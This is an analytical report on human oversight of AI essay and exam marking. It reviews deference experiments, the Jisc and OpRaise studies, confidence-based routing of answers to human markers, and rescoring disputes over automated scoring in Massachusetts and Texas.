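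The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but an exam board has no reason to assume from them that teachers who are confident with technology will check AI marks best.

Goulas and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They argue that teachers deferred to the harsh AI mark because they thought the AI was more competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, which makes cause and effect harder to separate.

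The main results are averages, so they do not show what share of teachers caught the error outright, and they include no marking times. Two later trials could fill some of these gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to give about 1,500 teachers no suggestion, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with reasons. Some of the suggestions would be deliberately wrong. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned for 3,000 teachers to mark a real handwritten script. A third would have no AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. The trials were due to end in January and July 2026, but neither registry entry gives results.

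### Evidence from tasks other than marking

There are so few marking trials that the next best evidence comes from other kinds of work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports on a health classification task with about 200 participants. Afterwards, 93% of those who had been warned that the AI made errors said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the rest. Noticing some errors is much easier than catching every one. People who accepted the AI's biased advice more freely also tended to find it more helpful, so an exam board should not judge a checking system by how much its markers like it.

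Following the AI can also improve people's work. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. The model was 95% accurate at this task, and the teachers who used it followed its suggestions and became more accurate.

Deferring to the engine can make a person's marks more accurate, which complicates the case against deference. Suppose an engine marks 95 answers in 100 correctly and a person marks 85 correctly. A person who always accepts the engine's mark will improve from 85 to 95 but catch none of the engine's five errors, so the checking adds nothing to the engine's accuracy.

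### What Jisc's trial found about oversight

Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, began a year-long trial of AI marking and feedback in 2025. Staff and students from 38 institutions took part, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. Staff used three education tools (Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic), and a second strand covered general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jisc set few rules but required human oversight wherever AI marked or commented on students' work.

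Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that keeping a human in the loop proved "more complex than one might initially think". The AI's feedback could steer staff who were supposed to review it critically. Checking could also shrink to a glance at the work and the feedback before clicking "next". Jisc attributes this partly to the trial's purpose, which was to reduce workload. Staff expected to be able to trust the AI, and careful checking would use up the time they had hoped to save.

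Jisc recommends "dual marking", in which the teacher reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. The AI then uses those notes to write a second draft of the feedback. Graide, which does not use a large language model, suggests comments that the teacher has already made on similar work, and the teacher checks that they fit.

Dual marking should reduce the AI's influence on the teacher's mark, particularly if the teacher has to record a mark before seeing the AI's. But its time savings would mostly not carry over to GCSEs. The AI saves time by checking the work against the criteria and writing detailed feedback. An exam board mainly needs a mark, and an examiner who has read the script and decided on one has already done most of the work of marking it.

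Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) reported that the trial might not save academics time in the long run. Jisc is more hopeful in its own account, saying that staff can combine oversight with time savings. But Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on AI products, told Times Higher Education that the benefit might be richer and more timely feedback for the same effort.

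Jisc collected its published findings from group sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations, and gives no figures for marking times, accuracy or how often staff changed an AI's mark. The findings are useful as a warning about what can go wrong, but they do not show how often it does.

### Why accuracy at one university may not carry over

The harm from deferring to an AI's marks depends on how often the AI is wrong, which varies from place to place. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three English universities had already marked. The study was part of OpRaise, a project led from Cambridge.

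The table shows results from OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* for a weighted average of the three models' marks. Band agreement is the share of assignments that the AI and the human marker put in the same degree class, such as a First.

| University | Assignments | Band agreement | Average difference (out of 100) | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
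| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

With samples of this size, the ten-point gap in band agreement between Cambridge and Nottingham could be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Manchester Metropolitan is too large to be.

According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers suspect that the differences are explained by the range of grades, which was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. The standard deviations support this only partly, since marks varied most at Manchester Metropolitan (11.2) but least at Nottingham (6.8, compared with 8.6 at Cambridge). The type of work also differed, with essays from supervised exams at Cambridge, coursework essays at Manchester Metropolitan and both at Nottingham. Three universities are too few to separate the effect of the type of work from that of the students or the markers.

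Choosing a better model would not have solved the problem, because GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge but the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan, where Claude did best. Corsi and colleagues also tried 27 versions of the prompt with each model. Claude and Gemini came closest to the human marks when the prompt left out the marking criteria, but staff in the Jisc trial found that AI tools worked better with clearly written criteria. A university that relied on general advice about prompts could therefore easily choose a poor one.

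All three models bunched their marks towards the middle. They typically gave several marks too few to an essay that people had marked at 75, and several too many to one marked at 50. Because the models shared this error, averaging their marks did not remove it. For the same reason, if a second language model checks the first, their agreement is not good evidence that the mark is right.

A smaller British study found the same bunching. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported that two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays, giving the weaker ones higher marks than human markers did and the stronger ones lower marks. On one essay, the AI and human marks differed by 40 out of 100.

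OPRAISE therefore recommends that each university test the exact system it plans to use on its own assignments, and keep monitoring it. This is sensible advice for exam boards too, which would need to test each subject and probably each type of question. The study had only one agreed human mark for each assignment, so Corsi and colleagues could not measure how often markers at the same university would have disagreed. Earlier studies they cite found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers.

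OpRaise did not test whether people would correct the AI's errors, but it warns that work pressure may lead markers to defer to the AI when they shouldn't. Where the AI's marks bunch toward the middle, deferring to them would give the best students too little credit and the weakest too much.

### Sending people only the doubtful answers

A board could save time by having people mark only the answers the AI is likely to get wrong, as Texas does with its low-confidence scripts. Researchers can test such a rule, as Singla and colleagues did, by replacing the AI's mark with an existing human mark wherever the rule requires a check. This method assumes that the checker doesn't see the AI's mark and is always right, so the results below are close to a best case.

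In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to mark 296 exams from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Each exam had 46 parts, worth 60 points in all. Teaching assistants had marked the exams as usual, and students received only those marks.

One rule accepted the AI's mark if it was at least a certain share of the available credit, and sent lower marks to a person. Earlier studies suggested that AI was more likely to mark a correct answer wrong than to mark a wrong answer correct. The last column below is calculated from Cvengros and Kortemeyer's figures and counts any difference from the assistant's mark as an error, even a quarter of a point.

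| Minimum credit for accepting the AI's mark | Answers sent to people | Accepted marks too low | Accepted marks too high | Errors left, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24% | 14% | 38% |
| 10% | 41% | 21% | 24% | 27% |
| 50% | 53% | 11% | 25% | 17% |
| 70% | 67% | 4% | 23% | 9% |
| 100% | 73% | 0% | 20% | 5% |

Errors fall as people mark more answers, whichever rule selects them. The 50% rule leaves a wrong mark on 17% of all answers, hardly better than the 18% that would remain if people marked a random 53%. The 10% rule does worse than random selection, because marking a random 41% would leave errors on only 22%. Many answers to which the AI gave almost no marks deserved almost none, so checking them took time and found relatively few mistakes.

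The rule is much better at protecting students from harsh marks. With a 50% minimum, about 5% of all answers keep a mark that is too low, compared with 11% under random checking. But the accepted marks are 0.08 of a point too high on average, which adds up to about 1.7 points over the exam. Strong students would probably gain most, since more of their answers pass the filter.

A second rule compared each mark with what the student's other answers would predict. It used a standard statistical model in which the expected share of credit for student $i$ on part $j$ is

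$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the student's ability, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the part, and $a_j$ is how sharply the part separates strong students from weak ones. The rule accepted the AI's mark if its share of the credit was within 0.5 of $p_{ij}$. People marked only 15% of answers, and students' totals on the accepted parts matched the human totals better than before. But the AI's marks on individual parts matched the assistants' marks exactly 64% of the time both with and without the rule.

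The assistants' marking cost about $2,250 for these students. Cvengros and Kortemeyer estimated that marking with the AI would cost $1,225 if people marked half the answers, but scanning the papers took another $1,400 of senior staff time. A department that already scans its exams would avoid the scanning cost.

### How well a model knows when it is wrong

Some systems ask the model how confident it is. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven openly available models. Each model decided whether an answer met one criterion and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The next table shows how many decisions people would have to make to keep errors among the model's remaining decisions to 10%, averaged across the four larger models.

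| Type of answer | Model correct without checking | Decisions sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers in school science | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers on electronics | 74% | 83% |
| Long answers in chemistry | 74% | 96% |

With a 5% limit on errors, at least 80% of decisions went to people even in the best runs. The models' output rarely indicated doubt, which made it hard to tell good decisions from bad ones. Asking each question five times worked no better, because all five answers matched in about 90% of cases, including many where they were wrong.

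Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues still recommend asking for the model's confidence, since it worked better than the two alternatives they tried. Corsi and colleagues found these confidence ratings uninformative for whole assignments. Newer models may give more accurate confidence ratings.

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, had more success after training a model on marked answers and correcting its confidence scores. The correction divides the model's raw score $z_g$ for each possible mark $g$ by a constant $T$:

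$$P(g) = \frac{e^{z_g/T}}{\sum_h e^{z_h/T}}$$

The sum covers every possible mark $h$. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident, and a $T$ below 1 makes it more confident. The best value of $T$ ranged from 0.34 to 1.82 across three sets of answers, so a board would need human-marked answers to set it for each exam. After the correction, marks given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, but the answers the model is least sure of stay mostly the same.

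Raikote and colleagues say their system can mark 35% to 65% of answers with a QWK of at least 0.80. Their detailed results are weaker. On a university data-mining exam, the system accepted 35% of its own marks with a QWK of 0.88, but that was only about 46 answers. On engineering answers, it accepted 45% with a QWK of 0.84. On school science questions it had not seen before, it never reached 0.80, and in one round QWK was 0.41. The results on unseen questions are the most relevant to English boards, which write new questions for each session.

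Boards also have to decide where to set the threshold. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes two earlier approaches. One sets a limit on errors and finds the threshold that meets it. The other uses Youden's index, which gives equal weight to the share of wrong marks flagged and the share of correct marks not flagged. The first suits exams better, because a wrong grade matters far more than an unnecessary check.

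### No More Marking's two designs

No More Marking sells schools an assessment service in which AI compares pairs of scripts and decides which is better. The company combines thousands of these comparisons into a scale. It turned to this method after early trials in which a language model gave marks directly and made some baffling decisions.

In No More Marking's first design, teachers also compare some pairs, and schools get a list of the cases where a teacher disagreed with the AI scale, ordered by the size of the disagreement. *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that people and AI agreed on 80% to 85% of comparisons across four large projects. The company reviewed the big disagreements, about one comparison in a thousand, and asked schools to do the same. It concluded that the human had made a mistake in every case it reviewed.

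That is encouraging, but the comparison favours the AI. It sets one teacher's decision against a scale built from thousands of AI judgements, so a careless slip by the teacher stands out, while a slip by the AI would largely average out. A bias that ran through all of the AI's judgements would not average out. The company was also reviewing its own product, apparently without hiding which choice was the AI's.

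The second design, Double Marker, is for GCSE English mock exams, which schools set as practice. In June and July 2026, 14 schools tried it with Year 10 students, aged fourteen and fifteen. No More Marking's *Double Marker* sets out the process:

1. The AI compares the scripts within each school and places them on a scale.
2. A 20% sample from every school is compared across schools, so that all the schools share one scale.
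3. Teachers mark a selected sample with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's marks. Each teacher marks the equivalent of six or seven scripts.
4. The company adjusts the AI's marks to bring them as close as possible to the teachers' marks, without being too harsh or too generous overall.
5. Large disagreements go to a senior marker, who can overrule the AI.

Blind marking in the third step is a strength because the teachers' marks give independent evidence of how harshly the AI marks. But the adjustment mainly corrects the scale. If the AI ranks an original essay below a dull one, it will probably still do so afterwards, and a teacher will notice only if the essay is in the sample. The senior marker's review could also be less independent if the flag reveals the AI's mark. Having the senior marker read the script before seeing that mark would avoid this with little extra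 work.

No More Marking called the pilot "very successful". Schools had their marks within two weeks, and the company says that teachers saved a lot of time and heads of department found the marks accurate. It did not publish how often teachers and the AI agreed, how many scripts went to senior markers or how many marks those markers changed. A larger trial with 50 schools was due to follow in the autumn, and it would be much more useful to exam boards if the company published these figures for it.

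### From volunteers to paid examiners

The Greek teachers each reviewed one piece of work in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, and no student's grade depended on the result. They also had a list of which answers were correct. An examiner reading an essay has no such list, so the engine's mark may seem more informative and influence the examiner more. But examiners have more reason to take care, because their board monitors them and can stop them from marking.

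Another difference is how often the engine is wrong. Every mark in the Greek experiment was wrong by 3 points out of 10, whereas an examiner might approve fifty sound marks before meeting a bad one, and might be reading less carefully by then. Tight deadlines or payment per script would add to the temptation to approve marks without checking them. A board can therefore learn from volunteer trials that people leave obvious errors in place, but not how many errors its own examiners would miss.

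An exam board could test whether seeing the engine's marks makes examiners miss more of its errors by attaching wrong engine marks to some of the seed scripts it already uses. Half the examiners would see the engine's marks and half would not. If examiners caught 90% of the planted errors without seeing the marks and 80% when they saw them, about 200 planted errors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. At five minutes each, the 400 extra scripts would take about 33 hours to mark, and the marking software could record how long each group spent on every script.

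## Errors and rescores after results were issued

In the Greek experiment, the researchers knew which marks were wrong because they had chosen them. In a live exam, an error that gets past the checks stays in the student's result until someone compares the work with the mark. In the American cases on record, a teacher or a school district usually made that comparison.

### A zero for a good essay

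Massachusetts sends school districts preliminary results from its MCAS tests and gives them time to report possible errors. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' marks did not fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, thought one essay's mark was off by one and another's by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

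The state education department, DESE, then had its contractor, Cognia, investigate. The fault had affected about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. Cognia had them rescored (the American term for re-marked), and DESE says it resolved the problem in early August. Families usually get full reports in the autumn, so most of them probably never saw the wrong marks. English boards have no comparable trial period before students get their results.

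Boston.com also reports that the fault affected an average of one or two students per district, which is inconsistent with the other figures, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

The teacher's report worked because a zero for a competent essay is obviously wrong. Careful markers often differ by one or two marks, so the other two essays alone would have been weak evidence. Teachers also have little reason to report a mark that is too high. DESE does not appear to have published how many of the 1,400 marks went up and how many went down.

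### What the Massachusetts checks could have caught

The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) has described the cause only as a "temporary technical issue" and does not appear to have said what failed or which grades were affected. The essay that scored zero must have come from grades 3 to 5, because DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* gives a maximum score of 7 for those grades and 8 for older students. ClassCloud, a vendor's newsletter, adds that the teacher taught third grade and that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays.

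It is also unclear whether the state's own checks had found any problem. People also mark 10% of the essays that the engine marks, which DESE says is to look for discrepancies. But DESE also says it "learned" of the fault while districts were checking their results, which suggests that neither the human marks nor the score statistics had revealed it.

If the 10% was a random sample, it should have contained about 140 of the damaged essays, which would have been easy to overlook. In Rhode Island's 2024 figures, between 1.3% and 3.9% of double-marked essays in grades 5 to 8 needed a third mark. At those rates, the roughly 75,000 double-marked essays in Massachusetts would have produced about 1,000 to 2,900 ordinary large disagreements. A scoring leader who settled disagreements one at a time might never have noticed that 140 of them had a common cause.

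The 10% may instead have been the essays the engine scored with the least confidence, as in Rhode Island that year. If so, a person would have read a damaged essay only if the engine had scored it with low confidence.

Monitoring the state average would not have helped much, because it would have fallen by only about 0.01 even if all 1,400 essays had lost 6 marks. But a temporary fault may have hit many essays in quick succession. If all 1,400 were in one batch of 5,000 and lost 3 marks each, that batch's average would have fallen by 0.84, which would have shown up on a control chart at once. DESE had the score distributions of randomly chosen batches rechecked, but only after the teacher's complaint.

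Crocker-Roberge told Boston.com that having people mark one essay in ten might not be enough. Even if people had marked a random 20%, they would not have read about 1,120 of the wrongly scored essays. A rule for investigating large gaps would probably have helped more than the extra marking.

### Eight zeros in ten

Nobody disputes the small fault in Massachusetts, but in Texas people disagree about whether there was a fault at all. The state's automated engine first marked live STAAR essays in December 2023. Roughly 8 in 10 written responses on that sitting's English II test scored zero, according to the teachers' union Texas AFT, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when people did all the marking.

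The state said that many autumn candidates are resitting a test they have already failed. "Population difference is driving the difference in scores", a spokesperson told the Texas Tribune. The Texas Education Agency let districts view the essays that had scored zero, but districts could not question the marks or request rescores at that viewing.

Both explanations fit the published figures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of the spring candidates and 90% of the autumn ones were resitting.

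| | Different students | Harsh engine |
|---|---|---|
| First-time candidates to whom people would give zero | 18% | 23% |
| Resitting candidates to whom people would give zero | 85% | 40% |
| Other autumn essays to which the engine wrongly gives zero | None | Two-thirds |
| Zeros in spring | 25% | 25% |
| Zeros in autumn | 78% | 79% |

In the first column the engine marks exactly as people would, while in the second it wrongly gives no credit to about 40% of all the autumn essays. Anyone who sees only the last two rows cannot tell these two cases apart.

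Human marks on the autumn essays would settle the matter. The state had some, because people marked about a quarter of the responses, but it does not appear to have published a comparison of human and AI marks for that sitting. It could also have compared the autumn zeros with the zeros given to students resitting in the spring, whose essays people had marked.

The evidence from spring 2024 supports the state's position. In that random sample, the engine gave slightly higher marks than people did on the same grade's essay. But Cambium had retrained the engine by then, and the sample left out essays that had received automatic zeros, so it cannot disprove the December charge.

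In Dallas the following spring, the share of fifth-graders who got a zero on the essay rose from 25% to 49%, according to the television station WFAA, and resitting cannot explain the rise. Stephanie Elizalde, the district's superintendent, said the only other change was the computer scoring. But the year group had also changed, and the essay question probably had too. The state replied that zeros had fallen in some grades across Texas. This is some evidence that the scoring engine was not harsh everywhere, but an engine can mark some questions harshly and others generously.

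### What the court decided

In August 2024, five Texas districts sued Mike Morath, the state's education commissioner, to stop publication of that year's school ratings, which depend heavily on STAAR results. Another 28 joined later. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that district leaders blamed the new scoring system for low reading scores. The districts' *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) accused Morath of introducing computer scoring without ensuring that scores remained valid and reliable.

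A county judge blocked the ratings in September 2024. On 3 July 2025, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the claims against Morath (*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*, 2025).

The state had called members of its technical advisory committee, including Andrew Ho, a Harvard testing specialist, who said automated marking did better than a second human marker would. The districts called school administrators, who described results they could not explain, such as an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science. The court held that the districts needed expert testimony to show that the scoring was unreliable, and they had offered none. It also thought there were "too many potential causes" to blame the scoring engine. The fifth-graders, for instance, had been in first grade when the pandemic closed their schools.

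The court added that with over 100 million questions answered, some strange results are bound to occur by chance. Chance can explain a handful of odd scores, but not a doubling of zeros among a large district's fifth-graders, which must have some cause in the students, the question or the marking.

The court observed that a human rescore that differs from the original mark shows a disagreement, but not which mark was "right". That is true of a single essay. But if several people marked each essay in a large random sample, experts could work out whether the engine was harsher than human markers, and by how much.

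The judges did not have such a sample. One judge, who agreed that the ratings should be released, would have let the districts obtain data from the state before the court ruled on the rest of the case. The districts had asked for essay scores and rescoring requests broken down by school and type of student. The majority called this "fishing in a pond containing millions of test answers". The districts therefore lost for lack of expert evidence, while the state and its contractor held much of the data an expert would have needed. The court decided whether Morath had acted within the law but did not determine what caused the zeros.

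### Rescores in Dallas and across Texas

While the lawsuit went on, districts began disputing marks through the ordinary process, in which a person marks the work again. The score cannot go down. Texas charges the district $50 only if the score does not improve, according to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*.

Dallas has requested rescores more than most districts. The Longview News-Journal reported the figures for Dallas in 2024 and 2025 and for Texas in 2025. *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the latest Dallas figures, and *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) gives the latest state figures.

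| | Submitted | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas 2024 | Over 4,600 answers | 43% |
| Dallas 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Dallas 2026 | Over 5,100 tests | 34% |
| Texas 2025 | About 21,600 tests | 28% by late July |
| Texas 2026 | 64,489 requests | About 21% |

The 2024 Dallas figure is higher than the 2,758 requests Menchaca reports for the whole state that spring, so the two figures must count different things.

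At one Dallas high school in 2025, rescoring raised the scores on 22 of 59 challenged tests, and seven students went from failing English to passing. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that the Arlington district submitted 4,370 rescore requests that year and that scores rose on about a quarter of its challenged tests in grades 3 to 8. The results came too late for that summer's school ratings. In December, 38 Arlington campuses received higher scores, according to the Austin Chronicle.

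Not everyone has the same chance of a rescore. The Dallas school's principal doubted that parents there, most of them on low incomes, would risk $50. Bot Mutiny reports that another district, North East, looked at its students' scores and decided not to apply. The same engine error might therefore be corrected for a student in Dallas but would not be for one in North East.

### Why challenged scripts mislead

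A third of challenged scores rose, but this doesn't show that a third of all marks are too low, because districts choose which tests to challenge. The state told one superintendent that districts typically submit only tests with a reasonable chance of changing. The fee for unsuccessful requests gives them a reason to be selective. With 65% of its 2025 requests unsuccessful, Dallas would have owed about $176,000, or $93 for each score that rose. If only a tenth had risen, it would have owed $450 for each one. Dallas does not appear to have published how it chose its tests.

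Let $p$ be the share of challenged scripts whose marks rise, and suppose that a script that deserves a higher mark is $k$ times as likely to be challenged as one that does not. The share of all scripts that deserve a higher mark is then

$$r = \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is one-third, $r$ is also one-third when schools choose at random ($k = 1$), 20% when $k$ is 2, and about 5% when $k$ is 10. Nobody has published the data needed to calculate $k$, so the Dallas figures are compatible with any of these.

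Requests for rescores across Texas tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the share that led to a higher score fell from 28% to about 21%. We would expect this pattern if schools first challenge the tests most likely to gain marks. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that requests had grown because superintendents had heard about the process from each other and the media. The increase in requests is therefore poor evidence that marking has got worse.

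Even the true value of $r$ would include ordinary disagreement between markers. In the state's 2024 random sample, the engine and a person gave different marks for essay ideas 46% of the time. If the human mark was higher in about half of those cases, re-marking essays at random and keeping only the increases would raise about 23% of ideas marks. Re-marking human-marked essays in the same way would also raise many marks.

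The state's preferred figure, by contrast, understates marking errors. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of written reading answers had their scores changed in 2026. But 3.2 million students were tested and rescoring requests covered only about 2% of tests, so the figure is calculated as if every unchallenged answer had been marked correctly.

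### How human-marked answers fared

Comparable figures for human marking are scarce. The best come from Texas, where more than 13,300 reading scores rose in 2026. People had given the original mark in 42% of these cases and the engine in the other 58%. Computers alone had marked about three-quarters of written answers the year before, so human marks seem to be overrepresented among those that rose.

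These figures do not show that people mark worse than the engine, because people get the answers that are hard for the engine to mark, and human markers also disagree more on those. Texas has not said how many of the challenged tests people had marked and how many the engine had marked, so nobody can calculate separate success rates. Still, the figures suggest that rescores do not mainly correct the engine's mistakes.

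Reviews of marking in England would make a poor comparison because reviewers must leave a reasonable mark unchanged and can lower a mark as well as raise it.

Texas also reviews some answers without waiting for a complaint. In 2026, experts reviewed all typed answers consisting of a word, number or phrase, including those from districts that would never have asked for a review. They raised the scores of about 27,200 students, or 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams they reviewed, The Texas Tribune reported in September. The automated engine had not marked any of these answers. The state gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" for "first" and might deserve credit under more flexible rules. These answers are much simpler than essays, so the 1.7% is not comparable with the 21%.

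### The third-grade essays

One set of rescores is too lopsided to be explained by ordinary disagreement. In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across Texas, scores rose on about 70% of the challenged third-grade tests.

For selection alone to turn a true rate of 20% into 85%, schools would have to be about 23 times as likely to challenge a script that deserved a higher mark as one that didn't. That might happen if they challenged only obvious mistakes, but there would have to be many of those. Automatic zeros are one possible cause. Nearly 16% of third-grade essays received one in 2024, no person checked them, and overturning one could easily add 4 points. The state could test this by publishing the original marks of the essays whose marks rose.

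In 2026, about half of Texas third-graders scored zero on the essay and none scored 9 or 10, according to *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* (Cave, 2026), written for a teachers' association. Cave suspects the question and the mark scheme as well as the engine. As with the December 2023 zeros, the score distribution cannot show what caused them. Blind human marking of a few hundred third-grade essays, including some that the engine scored zero, probably could.

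### First results from New Jersey

No marking error like the one in Massachusetts appears to have come to light in New Jersey since the first scores from its new tests came out in August and September 2026.

The absence of complaints is only mildly reassuring. The New Jersey Department of Education's *NJDOE OPRA Request W253184* (2026) records that when somebody asked for standard errors, reliability data and similar information, the state replied that it had not yet calculated them. This is understandable, since the request came before the results were out. But until figures on agreement appear, the absence of complaints may mean only that few teachers have compared essays with marks.

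The table sets these cases beside the English moderation failure described earlier, in which no AI was involved.

| Case | Who noticed | By what means | How long it took | Marks changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts essays, 2025 | A teacher | Compared essays with preliminary marks | About three weeks from report to repair | About 1,400 |
| Texas English II zeros, December 2023 | Districts and a teachers' union | Compared autumn and spring results | Cause still unsettled when the lawsuit failed 19 months later | No published figure |
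| Dallas, 2025 | The district | Paid for human rescores | Weeks after the end of the school year | About 1,900 |
| Arlington, 2025 | The district | Paid for human rescores | Until December, after the school ratings | About 25% of challenged tests in grades 3–8 |
| All Texas reading rescores, 2026 | More than 250 districts | Paid for human rescores | Totals reported in October | Over 13,300 |
| Texas typed answers, 2026 | The state's experts | Reviewed all the answers | Reported in September, after spring tests | About 27,200 students |
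| New Jersey, 2026 | Nobody so far | – | – | None reported |
| Pearson's check on moderators, England | Someone who complained | Complaint led to an investigation | 14 years | Pearson could not tell whether any should have |
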